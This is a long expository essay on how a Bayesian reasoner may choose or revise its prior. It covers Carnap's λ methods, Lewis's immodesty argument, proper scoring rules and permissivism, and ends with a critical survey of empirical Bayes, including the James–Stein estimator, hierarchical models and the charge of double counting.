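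Carnap thought that one could compare values of λ by their success. As French explains, he supposed the true frequencies known and worked out how far each method's estimates would miss them. If a coin lands heads with frequency *r*, the average squared error from samples of *s* tosses is

[s·r(1 − r) + (1/2 − r)²·λ²] / (s + λ)²

In Carnap's example, *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 10. The straight rule has an average squared error of 0.021. The best value of λ is 5.25, for which the formula gives an error of about 0.0138 (French prints 0.0124, apparently a slip). The imaginary tosses pull every estimate towards 1/2, which is the wrong direction as often as not, but they also make the estimates vary less. Carnap proved that in any world with at least two unlike things in it, some specifiable positive λ gives a lower average squared error than the straight rule.

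The trouble is that the best λ depends on what the world is like:

best λ = (1 − Σrᵢ²) / (Σrᵢ² − 1/k)

Here Σrᵢ², the sum of the squared frequencies of the kinds, measures how uniform the world is. It equals 1 if everything is of one kind and 1/*k* if all *k* kinds are equally common. The best λ is zero in a completely uniform world and grows without limit as the world approaches an even mixture. A reasoner would therefore need to know how uniform the world is to choose the best λ, but with that knowledge it would have little need for the method.

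Lewis suggested that the reasoner estimate Σrᵢ² using its current λ, put the estimate into the formula, and see whether the same λ comes out. Suppose it has seen three heads in ten tosses, out of a very long run. If it uses λ = 2, the formula gives about 4.6 as a better value. If it adopts 4.6 and repeats the exercise, it gets about 6.4. The values keep rising until they reach 14, where the formula returns the same value. Without any new tosses, its probability for heads on the next toss has risen from 0.33 to 0.42.

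Lewis proved that, on a given sample, exactly one λ is immodest. This does not solve the problem of choosing a prior, because the immodest value is zero when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of thing. A reasoner that had seen a single thing would have to be certain that the next would be of the same kind. With no evidence at all, it would have to be certain that any two things are alike. If λ = 0 is unreasonable and every other λ is unstable, the reasoner has no acceptable method. Lewis took this as a reason to look for more methods or a different measure of accuracy, and he preferred to change the measure.

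Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error and that, on a corrected calculation, every admissible λ is immodest. If so, the test cannot help choose among them. Lewis's reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), describes the correction as a remedy that disregards circumstances ruled out by the evidence when estimating accuracy.

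In the coin example, Carnap's measure averages over all the samples that the coin might have produced, including ones with eight heads in ten, but the reasoner knows that its own sample had three. If it uses λ = 2 and considers only that sample, its expected value for the frequency of heads is 1/3, and by its own probabilities no other estimate has a smaller expected squared error. For a reasoner that uses λ = 14, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 0.42, so neither reasoner has a reason to change its λ.

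### Scores that favour one's own probabilities

The result does not depend on Carnap's family of methods. Suppose a reasoner gives some claim probability *p*, and is considering whether to adopt *q* instead. The Brier score, a common measure of inaccuracy, is the squared distance from the truth: (1 − *q*)² if the claim is true and *q*² if it is false. The reasoner's expected penalty for adopting *q* is

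p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right does not depend on *q*. The second is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the reasoner expects the lowest penalty if it keeps its current probability. The coin reasoner whose probability is 0.75 after one head expects a penalty of 0.1875 if it stays there and 0.21 if it moves to 0.9.

A strictly proper score is a measure on which every coherent reasoner expects its own probabilities to do better than any others. Some natural-looking measures, such as plain distance from the truth, are not strictly proper. On that measure, a reasoner with a probability of 0.75 would expect a penalty of 0.375 if it stayed there, but only 0.25 if it moved to 1. A reasoner that tried to minimize this penalty would abandon nearly every opinion it formed. Ye reports that the main argument against such measures is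 that they would rule out some probabilities as irrational whatever the evidence, though each of those probabilities might be the right response to some evidence.

A similar result holds for plans. Pettigrew's *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020) discusses a 2006 argument by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. They showed that, if accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, a reasoner choosing in advance how to respond to evidence expects to get the most accurate posteriors by conditioning its present prior. So it will not want to replace that prior before the data come in, either.

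Accuracy alone, then, never favours switching to a specified rival. For this to hold, the reasoner must be coherent, care only about accuracy, measure it with a strictly proper score and choose the option with the best expected result. Its choice must also not affect what it learns later. The rival must be a specific distribution, because a reasoner can consistently believe that a better distribution exists without knowing which one it is.

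Even so, the result is a poor defence of any particular prior. Strictly proper scores make every coherent reasoner immodest, meaning that it expects its own probabilities to score best, so immodesty can't distinguish a careful reasoner from a careless one. The reasoner that counted one head twice and reached 0.9 instead of the correct 0.75 is also immodest. By its own probabilities, it expects a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 0.9 and 0.1125 for reporting 0.75, so this comparison doesn't reveal its mistake.

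### Changing a prior in order to learn more

Ye accepts that a reasoner should aim to maximise expected accuracy, as judged by a strictly proper measure. Ye's argument for changing priors is based on the effects of holding them. A diner knows that the chicken salad gives pleasure worth 1, and thinks the duck-egg soup equally likely to be worth 5 or −5. For a single visit, the salad is the better choice. Over two visits, starting with the soup has the higher expected total, 3 against 2, because a diner who hates it can order the salad next time. A prior might be worth trying for the same reason.

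In Ye's starkest case, a reasoner assigns probability 1/2 to each of two possible worlds. God offers to reveal which world is actual if the reasoner first changes its probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. Ye adds up the reasoner's accuracy at two moments, before and after the revelation would come. Accuracy here is the negative of the Brier penalty summed over both worlds, so higher is better.

If the reasoner refuses, it loses (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2 at each moment, for a total score of −1. If it accepts, it loses 8/9 at the first moment if the first world is actual and 2/9 if the second is, for an expected loss of 5/9 under its original probabilities. At the second moment it knows the truth and loses nothing. Its expected total score is therefore −5/9, which is better than −1 because accepting lowers its expected accuracy by 1/18 at the first moment but raises it by 1/2 at the second.

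Suppose the revelation might not follow, and the reasoner keeps its new probabilities if it doesn't. Accepting still raises the expected total as long as the chance of the revelation is more than one in five.

Ye thinks real cases exist. People find flaws more easily in reasoning that goes against their beliefs, so someone who has given up a prior may see its flaws more easily. A scientist who becomes confident in a theory may run experiments that a neutral colleague would not bother with. Ye grants that the benefit shrinks late in an inquiry, when there is little left to find out, and vanishes if the evidence will arrive whatever one believes. It may also be limited to non-ideal reasoners, since a reasoner that could choose to run the experiment without first believing in its outcome would gain much less.

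Evidentialists, who hold that a belief should fit the evidence and nothing else, will object that nothing in the reasoner's evidence supports giving the second world a probability of 2/3. Ye replies that the argument is meant for people who already judge a change of prior by its expected accuracy, which evidentialists do not. Ye adds that violations of evidentialism should become rarer as an inquiry goes on, because there is less left to learn, and compares this to learning programs that try random actions often at first and seldom later.

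The second reply limits the damage but does not make the 2/3 any better supported at the moment of the switch. God could have asked for 2/3 and 1/3 instead, and the expected total would still have been −5/9. The offer therefore gives the reasoner no reason to think the second world more likely. It only rewards the reasoner for believing so, with accuracy instead of money. Once the reasoner has switched, it expects to lose 4/9 by keeping its new probabilities and 1/2 by returning to the old ones, so even if the revelation never came, it would expect no gain in accuracy from switching back.

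Ye's case shows that a reasoner can have a good reason to bring about a change in its own prior. But all of the benefit comes from data the reasoner has yet to see, so the argument doesn't support adopting a new prior because of data it already has.

### Moving between permissible standards

Permissivism is the view that uniqueness is false and several standards may be rational on the same evidence. If so, a reasoner might seem free to move among them. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) borrows Gideon Rosen's example of palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs despite having access to the same books and papers. On Schoenfield's account, what each of them should believe depends on the evidence and their own epistemic standards, and more than one set of standards is reasonable.

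Roger White objected that if opposite beliefs are equally rational, a person might as well take a pill that induces one of them at random. Schoenfield answers that having a set of standards involves taking them to be a good guide to the truth, so a person would expect a pill that changed her standards to make her less accurate. This immodesty lets a permissivist regard someone else's standards as just as rational as her own but less likely to lead to the truth.

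Schoenfield admits that nobody can give an independent reason for preferring their own standards, and adds that a believer in uniqueness is no better off. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that the appeal to standards doesn't remove the arbitrariness. Podgorski's *Dynamic Permissivism* illustrates the worry with a scientist who flips a coin to decide which of two sets of standards a child will grow up with. Learning this later would plausibly shake the person's confidence, and it would be little comfort that their beliefs look good by the standards they happened to get.

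Schoenfield's view lets standards differ between people but gives no one a reason to change their own. In *A Defense of Intrapersonal Belief Permissivism*, Jackson (2019) argues that one person can rationally hold different attitudes at different times on the same evidence. In a case from Igor Douven, a juror reasonably concludes that Smith is guilty, then suddenly realizes that the evidence is better explained if Smith's butler did it. Rationality does not require brilliant insights, so the juror was rational both before and after having one. Jackson does not rely on the stronger claim that a person may choose either belief at a single moment. Something else must change before the person switches, such as how long they have thought or which possibilities they have in mind, so they cannot switch at random.

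Podgorski gets a similar result from rules about when to reconsider. Suppose there are three pieces of evidence, none weighty enough alone to reopen a question, though any two arriving together are. The first and second together support a claim, while the first and third together support its denial. Someone who receives the first and second together and the third later will end up believing the claim, while someone who receives the first and third together and the second later will end up denying it. Both have the same evidence, and Podgorski counts both as rational.

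Jackson and Podgorski write about plain belief rather than degrees of belief, and neither case requires a change of standard. The juror noticed something, and Podgorski's two thinkers never weighed all their evidence together. Podgorski's view could be true even if each body of evidence supports exactly one set of attitudes. A reasoner that conditions on everything it knows would reach the same probabilities whichever order it considered the evidence in. These arguments are grounds for excusing reasoners with limited time and attention, but not for replacing a prior.

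Callahan (2019), in *Epistemic Existentialism*, comes closer to doing so. She holds that what it is rational to believe is partly up to us, and can change over time as a person makes different epistemic commitments. On this view, the scientist who came to care more about unification than simplicity may have done nothing wrong. But the change would rest on her commitment, not on anything she learned.

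Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, asks how far such freedom goes. In his example there are three possible worlds and no evidence, and the reasoner's attitude to risk permits three priors: (5/12, 5/12, 2/12) and the two other arrangements of the same numbers. The reasoner may not run through all three in quick succession while it still relies on the first, because it then expects the others to be less accurate. On the Brier score summed over the three worlds, it expects either change to increase its inaccuracy by 1/8.

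The reasoner might instead stop relying on its first prior, return to its starting position and choose a prior again. Pettigrew calls this decision "arational" because the reasoner is deciding whether to give up the standpoint from which it makes decisions, so it has no standpoint from which to decide rationally. He thinks people seldom do this, but that they might after a psychological crisis or after realising that their attitudes are arbitrary products of their upbringing.

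A reasoner that has already seen the data can legitimately replace its prior only if the data play no part in choosing the new one. This holds even though all three priors were permissible, because being allowed to hold a prior doesn't mean being allowed to use the data as a reason for choosing it.

### Choosing the posterior directly

If a reasoner can go back to the start at any time, why does it need a prior at all? It could choose suitable probabilities from its current evidence instead. The question is pressing for Pettigrew, who thinks that reasoners choose their priors by a rule that needs no probabilities. For each candidate prior, the reasoner lists that prior's accuracy in each possible world, from highest to lowest. It multiplies these figures by fixed weights, which express its attitude to risk, adds the results, and picks a candidate with the highest total. It could apply the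 same rule again whenever evidence arrives.

The rule has a weakness even at the start, because it treats all worlds alike. If it permits one prior, it also permits every prior that has the same probabilities reassigned among the worlds in any way. Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, objects that a rational prior must favour some possibilities over others, such as worlds in which observed patterns continue.

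Repeating the rule makes matters worse because, as Pettigrew shows in *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, it would return the original candidates, which still give some probability to worlds that the evidence has excluded. If the reasoner considers only candidates that give those worlds zero, the Brier score can still lead it to a different posterior from the one conditioning gives. This difference might count against conditioning, but Pettigrew and Ray Briggs argue for it. They show that if a reasoner plans to respond to evidence in some way other than conditioning its prior, some other prior and plan have greater total accuracy whatever happens.

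The double counter illustrates this. Before the toss, it gives 0.375 to each of the two cases where the toss matches the coin's type (A with heads, B with tails) and 0.125 to each of the others. It plans to give the matching type 0.9 afterwards. By comparison, a reasoner that starts with 0.42 for each matching case and 0.08 for each of the others, and then conditions, gives the matching type 0.84. The table adds the Brier penalties for the prior and the posterior, summed over all four cases.

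| What happens | Double counter | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Toss matches the coin's type | 0.5825 | 0.5768 |
| Toss does not match | 2.6825 | 2.6168 |

The alternative does better either way. This is the accuracy counterpart of the Dutch book, and it has the same limitation. It shows that the double counter's prior and plan are incompatible, but not which of them to change. The alternative in the table changes both, and its prior treats each type of coin as landing on its favoured side 84 per cent of the time instead of 75.

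Perhaps the reasoner should use its attitude to risk to choose the prior and the plan as a package. Pettigrew tries this with three worlds and weights of 1/6 for the best case, 1/2 for the middle one and 1/3 for the worst. If the evidence will identify the actual world, the prior in the best package gives each world 1/3. If the evidence will reveal only whether the third world is actual, that prior is about 0.333, 0.429 and 0.238. A reasoner at the beginning of its life does not know what kind of evidence it will get, so it cannot tell which package to choose. Pettigrew concludes that it should choose a prior once and then use that prior to choose everything else, including its posteriors.

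For that last step he adopts a proposal by Dmitri Gallow. When a reasoner learns something, it stops caring how accurate it would have been in the worlds it has just ruled out, and so gives every candidate the same fixed score in those worlds. It then picks the candidate that its prior expects to be most accurate. This is much the same repair that Spielman made to Lewis's calculation, but it now yields a rule for updating. In the coin case, once heads has come up, only "A with heads" (0.375) and "B with heads" (0.125) still matter. The part of the expected penalty that depends on the new probability *q* for type A is

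0.375(1 − q)² + 0.125q²

which is least at *q* = 0.75, the value that conditioning gives.

Pettigrew argues that once the reasoner has changed what it cares about, the old prior no longer ranks highest by its own probabilities. The prior then recommends the posterior as its replacement. Pettigrew offers this in answer to a possible objection, that the prior has lost its authority because it still gives probability to tails.

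## Estimating the prior from the data

According to the arguments so far, a reasoner should not choose its prior by looking at the data it is about to condition on. Many statisticians do this when they use empirical Bayes, usually by picking the member of a family of priors that best fits the data. This often gives more accurate answers than methods that use the data only once, even though it looks like double counting.

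### Learning from similar cases

Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, considered recurring estimation problems. Suppose an insurer has to estimate the accident rates of many drivers, and the true rates follow some distribution G. Because G is a fact about the population rather than an opinion, an insurer who knew G should use it as the prior, but G is usually unknown.

Robbins found that the insurer can sometimes do without it. If accidents follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, a driver with true rate λ has *x* accidents in a year with probability e^(−λ)λˣ/x!. Multiplying this by λ gives *x* + 1 times the probability of *x* + 1 accidents. The expected rate of a driver who had *x* accidents is therefore

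(x + 1) × P(x + 1 accidents) / P(x accidents)

where both probabilities are for a driver picked at random. G no longer appears, and the insurer can estimate the two probabilities by counting. If 600 of its drivers had no accidents last year and 240 had one, its estimate for a driver with a clean record is 1 × 240/600 = 0.4 accidents a year. As the number of drivers grows, this converges to the estimate of a Bayesian who knew G. In one of Robbins's examples, the true rates average 10 with a variance of 1, and knowing this cuts the expected squared error to one eleventh of the error from using raw counts.

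The formula can fail badly in small samples. If three drivers had four accidents each and nobody had five, it gives those three an estimated accident rate of zero, which no prior could justify. Many later methods avoid this by estimating the prior itself.

In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (1975), Bradley Efron and Carl Morris applied the idea to baseball, using a formula due to Charles Stein and Willard James. They used the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of it. Efron's later chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the figures. The obvious forecast is each player's own average so far. The empirical Bayes forecast moves each average about four fifths of the way towards the group's mean of 0.265. Roberto Clemente's 0.400 became 0.294, and he went on to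 hit 0.346. Thurman Munson's 0.178 became 0.247, and he went on to hit 0.316. Over all 18 players, the total squared error of the empirical Bayes forecast was 0.28 times that of the obvious one.

According to Swarthmore College's notes on the data, these were the players with exactly 45 attempts on a particular date, and the selection was meant to include Clemente as a presumed outlier. If anything, including him made the test harder for a method that moves every estimate towards the average.

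### Ten groups and one group

A simpler example shows where the prior comes from. Suppose ten groups each have an unknown true effect θᵢ, and a study of each group gives an observation xᵢ, which is the true effect plus measurement error with variance 1. The true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with unknown variance A. If the reasoner knew A, its posterior for each effect would be a bell curve with mean Bxᵢ and variance B, where

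B = A / (A + 1)

Every observation shrinks towards zero by the same factor B. The hyperparameter A determines how much.

To estimate A, the reasoner can use the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a whole prior. The observations vary both because the true effects differ and because of measurement error, so each has variance A + 1. For N groups with mean squared observation *m*, the marginal likelihood is proportional to

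(A + 1)^(−N/2) × exp(−Nm / (2(A + 1)))

This is largest when A + 1 = *m*, or when A = 0 if *m* is below 1. A narrower prior makes the large observations too improbable, and a wider one assigns too much probability to values that did not occur. If the mean squared observation is 3, the estimate of A is 2 and B is 2/3, so a group with an observation of 3 has an estimated effect of 2.

Now suppose there is only one group, and its observation is 3. The mean squared observation is 9, so the estimate of A is 8, B is 8/9 and the estimated effect is 2.67. The reasoner has used the same observation to set the prior and to update it. A large observation produces a wide prior, under which large effects are unsurprising, so the estimate shrinks very little. A small observation produces a narrow prior, so the estimate shrinks a lot. If the observation is 0.9, the estimate of A is zero, and the reasoner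 becomes certain that the effect is exactly zero.

Each of the ten groups also influences its own prior, but much less. If one observation is 3, the squares of the other nine add up to 21. Those nine alone would give an A of 1.33, a factor of 0.57 and an estimate of 1.71 instead of 2. The difference comes from the group's own contribution to its prior, and it would be tiny with a thousand groups.

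### Lindley's charge

Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian statistician, reportedly said that the only thing worse than a frequentist was an empirical Bayesian. Frequentists judge methods by how often they would err in repeated use and assign no probabilities to fixed unknown quantities. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains that the objection to empirical Bayesians is that they use the data twice. They choose a prior based on the data, then compute a posterior from the same data as if the prior had come first.

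They add that the answer depends on how the analyst estimates the hyperparameter, even with the same data and likelihood. In the ten-group example, maximising the marginal likelihood gives a shrinkage factor of 0.67. The James–Stein formula, 1 − (N − 2)/Σxᵢ², gives 1 − 8/30 = 0.73.

The earlier example of a coin drawn from one of two equally likely boxes shows what goes wrong. Nine in ten coins are type A in the first box, and one in ten in the second. After one head, the marginal likelihood is 0.7 for the first box and 0.3 for the second, so an empirical Bayesian adopts the first box's prior of 0.9 for type A. Conditioning on the head then raises the probability of type A to 0.96, but the correct probability is 0.75.

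The hierarchical reasoner keeps both boxes in play. It works out the posterior for type A under each box, which is 0.96 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and averages these using the boxes' own posterior probabilities:

0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75

The result is right even though the head affects both numbers in each product, so the data can appear twice in a calculation without being double counted. The empirical Bayesian's mistake was to treat the first box as certain when the head had made it only 70 per cent probable.

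### The uncertainty that the plug-in drops

In the ten-group example, with *x* standing for all the data, the two methods give these posteriors for a group's effect:

hierarchical: p(θᵢ | x) = ∫ p(θᵢ | xᵢ, A) p(A | x) dA

plug-in: p(θᵢ | xᵢ, Â)

The hierarchical reasoner averages over every value of A, weighted by its posterior probability. The plug-in uses only the estimate Â. The law of total variance shows what this leaves out:

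Var(θᵢ | x) = E[Var(θᵢ | xᵢ, A) | x] + Var(E[θᵢ | xᵢ, A] | x)

The first term is the average uncertainty that would remain if A were known. The second is the uncertainty that comes from not knowing A, since different values of A give different estimates. The plug-in has no second term. In this example the right-hand side becomes

E[B | x] + xᵢ² × Var(B | x)

so the omission matters most for extreme observations.

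To calculate this, the reasoner needs a hyperprior, a prior for the hyperparameter. If the hyperprior makes all values of A equally probable, the posterior mean of B is 0.733 and its variance is 0.018. For a group with an observation of 3, the total variance is 0.733 + 0.160 = 0.893, and an approximate 95 per cent interval is 2.2 ± 1.85. The plug-in with A = 2 has a variance of 0.667 and an interval of 2 ± 1.60. Most of the difference in variance comes from the 0.160 term, which the plug-in omits.

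Efron's chapter gives a similar correction for the baseball data. For a player as far above average as Clemente, the corrected interval is about 1.6 times as long as the plug-in one. Munson's plug-in interval ends at about 0.306, below his later average of 0.316, whereas the corrected interval extends to 0.324. One miss among 18 players is about what 95 per cent intervals should produce, so this example does not show a general fault in the plug-in intervals.

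The better evidence comes from calculations that Polson and colleagues cite, by Morris in 1983, Laird and Louis in 1987, and Carlin and Gelfand in 1990. These show that plug-in intervals contain the true value less often than they should, and that the shortfall depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameter. Laird and Louis proposed corrections that restore the missing uncertainty.

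Estimating the prior from the data can give an extreme result when analysts choose which variables to include in a regression. Suppose each candidate variable belongs in the model with the same unknown probability *p*. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, describe a finding by Scott and Berger that the estimate of *p* can be exactly 0 or 1. The fitted prior then assigns probability 1 to the model with no variables or to the model with all of them. No reasonable analyst would be certain of either after seeing a limited amount of data.

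### Empirical Bayes as an approximation

The statistician I. J. Good was more sympathetic. He called the method type II maximum likelihood and treated it as an approximation to the hierarchical answer. If the hyperprior is nearly flat, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood is close to the most probable value of the hyperparameter. If the marginal likelihood also has a sharp peak, the other values carry so little weight that ignoring them barely changes the answer.

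In the ten-group example, the peak is broad, and the data are 38 per cent as probable under A = 5 as under the best value, A = 2. With a hundred groups and the same mean squared observation, that figure falls below 0.01 per cent. Polson and colleagues point to William DuMouchel's system for finding dangerous side effects in reports about medicines. It estimates five hyperparameters from thousands of drug-event combinations, and a full hierarchical analysis gives almost the same answers.

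In 1981 Lindley and John Deely proposed putting a proper hyperprior on the hyperparameter and conditioning on everything. This works even with one group, though the hyperprior then strongly affects the result. If the reasoner initially thinks A is equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 8, a single observation of 3 raises the probability of A = 8 to 54 per cent, because wide priors make large observations more probable. The estimated effect is then 2.25, compared with 2.67 for the plug-in estimate. The observation still affects how much it is shrunk, but only through conditioning.

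Good's reading also covers many everyday analyses that nobody calls empirical Bayes. Egidi and colleagues discuss an example from Andrew Gelman, in which an analyst rescales the variables in a regression by their observed spread and then applies a standard prior. This makes the prior depend on the data, but Gelman sees it as approximating a hierarchical model in which the population spread is unknown. Egidi and colleagues defend their own prior partly on the same grounds. It mixes an informative prior with a vague one, and gives the vague one more weight the more the data conflict with the informative one.

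Petrone and colleagues asked when the approximation becomes exact. They compared the empirical Bayes posterior with that of an ordinary Bayesian as the amount of data grew. The two merge in a weak sense, giving nearly the same average for any bounded, continuous function of the unknown quantity. Every Bayesian can be sure of this in advance if and only if the empirical Bayes posterior is consistent, meaning that it concentrates on the true value whatever that value is. The conditions that guarantee consistency are stricter for empirical Bayes than for a fixed prior.

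The posterior distributions as a whole may still differ. Suppose one effect θ is measured repeatedly, and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance A. If θ is not zero, the estimate of A converges to θ², the variance that gives the true effect the highest prior density, and the posteriors merge fully. Petrone and colleagues call such a limit an "oracle" choice because someone who knew the truth would make it. If θ is exactly zero, the prior density at zero increases without limit as A shrinks. However many measurements there are, the estimate of A is then exactly zero about 68 per cent of the time. When that happens, the reasoner becomes certain that θ is zero, while an ordinary Bayesian would conclude only that θ is close to zero.

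Merging is a limited defence of empirical Bayes. Two Bayesians with different fixed priors will usually merge as well, because enough data overwhelm almost any prior. Their eventual agreement does not establish how confident a reasoner with data from ten groups should be now.

### Guarantees that need no beliefs

Frequentists can defend the method without treating the fitted prior as anyone's opinion. James and Stein proved in 1961 that, with three or more groups and normal measurement errors of known, equal variance, their shrinkage formula has a lower expected total squared error than the raw observations. This holds for every possible set of true effects, even if they did not come from a bell curve or any other distribution. If the effects did come from a bell curve with A = 2, the formula's expected total error for ten groups is only 10 per cent higher than that of someone who knew A.

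The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make the estimate for an individual group worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation in which nine true effects lay between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth was 4. Shrinkage reduced the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the tenth group's error, from 1.08 to 2.04. One compromise is to keep each estimate within one standard error of its observation. In the baseball example, this rule would have made Clemente's forecast 0.334 and given up only about a tenth of the overall gain.

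A related aim is calibration. *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* (2025) describes a long series of hypothetical experiments whose true parameters come from some distribution. If the analyst's prior matches that distribution, the posterior probabilities match long-run frequencies. This is a reason to estimate the prior from data if a prior chosen by judgment is likely to be wrong.

Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, argues that many successful priors could not be beliefs. An analyst who models thousands of parameters as independent draws from one known distribution is implicitly almost certain that the average of the first half will be close to the average of the second half. Few analysts would hold to that belief if the data suggested otherwise. Ritov regards the priors that work well in such problems as frequentist tools built with Bayesian techniques.

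On this view, the prior that an empirical Bayesian fits to the data is not a belief, so fitting it does not revise a prior belief. Ritov accepts that the fitted posterior is then not a belief either. A reasoner cannot use a guarantee about total squared error to find the probability that an effect exceeds 2.

### The dispute over "Bayesian empirical Bayes"

Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025), in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*, extend the method to data with more structure than a list of similar groups. They start from a symmetry, an assumption that certain rearrangements of the data don't change the probabilities. If the order of the groups makes no difference, then by a theorem of Bruno de Finetti the probabilities have a hierarchical form, as if someone first drew a prior *g* at random and then drew each effect independently from *g*. Other symmetries lead to other forms. For example, one might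 assume that the probabilities stay the same when the rows (patients) and columns (genes) of a table of gene activity are reordered, or when positions on a map of air pollution are shifted.

Wu and colleagues describe empirical Bayes as hierarchical inference that replaces the distribution over *g* with a single estimate, which they find by maximising the marginal likelihood. They argue that all the data come from one *g*, so a full posterior should concentrate on it as the data grow, and that a single estimate is easier to calculate.

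Polson and colleagues object that the name comes from Deely and Lindley, who put a proper hyperprior on the unknown prior, whereas Wu and colleagues estimate *g* and then treat the estimate as known. The symmetry theorems establish the form of the model but do not determine *g*, and an entire function is harder to estimate than a single variance. Polson and colleagues think this approach still uses the data twice, only one level higher. They recommend a prior over *g*, and argue that modern computing has made the full calculation fast enough that there is little excuse for the shortcut.

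The experiments by Wu and colleagues support part of each case. Their method for tables had lower error than two other empirical Bayes methods in 50 of 60 simulated settings. Another simulation compared this method with a more flexible version that also used information about each row and column. In the linear setting, errors as a percentage of those from the raw data were as follows.

| Size of table | Simpler prior | More flexible prior |
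|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 16.95 | 35.21 |
| 50 × 50 | 13.16 | 14.09 |
| 100 × 100 | 12.99 | 10.09 |

The more flexible prior did worse until there were enough data to estimate it, a weakness Polson and colleagues stress. But these figures measure the accuracy of point estimates, and the critics' main concern is intervals that are too narrow. Polson and colleagues argue mostly from theory and earlier results. They admit that hyperpriors can be hard to specify and their preferred models can be slow to compute.

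They also ask which full Bayesian calculation the shortcut is supposed to approximate. For Wu and colleagues, it is the posterior under the true distribution that *g* came from. But nobody knows that distribution, so an analyst cannot measure how far the shortcut is from its target. With an explicit hyperprior, the analyst can compute both answers and compare them. That seems a good reason to write one down, even if the shortcut turns out to be accurate enough.

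### A prior that agrees with its own posteriors

Dardanoni and Demichelis (2024), in *Rational Expectations in Empirical Bayes*, justify the fitted prior differently, by requiring it to equal the average of the posteriors it produces across all observed cases. They call this "coherence", though it is stronger than obeying the laws of probability. They add a stability condition that a type with zero prior probability should stay at zero if the reasoner gives it a tiny probability and updates.

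In their example, bad goalkeepers save 5 per cent of penalties and good ones save 90 per cent. Two goalkeepers each face one penalty, and one of them saves it. Three priors equal their own average posterior: those that set the probability of a goalkeeper being bad to 0, 0.471 or 1. Only the prior of 0.471 is stable. In general, the stable priors are exactly those that maximise the marginal likelihood, so the two conditions are another way to derive empirical Bayes.

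The requirement makes sense when there are many cases. If a prior correctly describes a population, the average posterior over a large sample should be close to that prior, and a big discrepancy suggests that the prior is wrong. But in a small sample, even a correct prior will differ from the average posterior by chance, and insisting on exact agreement fits the prior to noise.

With a single case, the requirement supports double counting. For the coin that landed heads once, the only priors that equal their own posterior are 0 and 1, and only 1, certainty that the coin is type A, is stable. The double counter, who keeps reusing the same head, moves from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.9 and on toward 1.

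The fitted priors can also look odd as beliefs. Dardanoni and Demichelis consider eight goalkeepers who face ten penalties each. Out of 999 possible levels of ability, the fitted prior gives positive probability to just three, with save rates of 0.1, 48.3 and 90 per cent. Someone who held this prior as a belief would be certain that no goalkeeper saves 60 per cent of penalties, which data from eight goalkeepers could not justify.

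### An impossibility result

Empirical Bayes selects one prior from a family. Chambers and Hayashi (2005), in *Bayesian consistent prior selection*, prove that a reasoner cannot always make such selections in a way that is consistent with conditioning. In their setting, information arrives as a set of possible priors. For example, a reasoner might learn that the mix of red, blue and green balls in an urn lies within some set, and have to choose its probabilities for the next ball from that set. If it then learns that the ball is not green, it conditions both its own probabilities and every mix in the set. Chambers and Hayashi require its conditioned probabilities to match those it would have chosen if it had started with the conditioned set.

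With three or more possible outcomes, no rule for choosing meets this requirement. The proof uses four sets of mixes, which allow the following ranges for the ratios between colours.

| Set | Red to blue | Red to green | Blue to green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 |
| 2 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1/3 to 1 |

Sets 1 and 2 allow the same ratios of red to blue, so they become identical if the ball is not green. They also become identical if it is not blue. The reasoner must therefore choose the same ratio of red to blue, and of red to green, from both sets. Those two ratios determine all three probabilities, so it must choose the same probabilities from both. Sets 2 and 3 also match in two columns, as do sets 3 and 4, so it must choose the same probabilities from all four. But set 1 makes blue at least three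 times as probable as green, while set 4 makes blue no more probable than green.

The reasoner has to give up one of four things: having a single prior, choosing that prior from the set it was given, conditioning, or making its choice depend only on its current information. A hierarchical reasoner gives up the last, because it weights the possible mixes once, at the start, and its later probabilities depend on those weights as well as on which mixes remain. Chambers and Hayashi also show that the reasoner cannot avoid this choice by always narrowing the set to a smaller one instead of to a single prior.

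The theorem does not apply directly to empirical Bayes, which learns from samples rather than announced sets, but empirical Bayes has a similar conflict with conditioning over time. Suppose the observation of 3 arrives first. The plug-in value of A is then 8, and the estimated effect is 2.67. After the other nine observations arrive, A and the estimate both fall to 2. A reasoner that held the prior with A = 8 would have kept its estimate at 2.67, because the groups are independent once A is known, so the change comes from selecting the prior again. A hierarchical reasoner that began with A equally likely to be 0.5, 2 or 8 also lowers its estimate, from 2.25 to 1.90, but does so entirely by conditioning.

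### Revision or approximation?

When there are many similar cases, empirical Bayes is best understood as a way to approximate conditioning a larger prior on the data. The larger prior combines the family of priors with a hyperprior over it, and the data leave it unchanged. The reasoner changes only its opinion about the population, as it would have by conditioning exactly. The difference between the plug-in and hierarchical answers is a calculation error whose size the reasoner can check.

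This reading fails when there are few cases, or when the fitted prior gives probability zero to possibilities that the data have not excluded. Fitting a prior to a single observation, or estimating a hyperparameter at exactly zero, can produce certainty that no sensible hyperprior would support. In these cases the reasoner has used the same data twice, first to replace its prior and then to update the new one.

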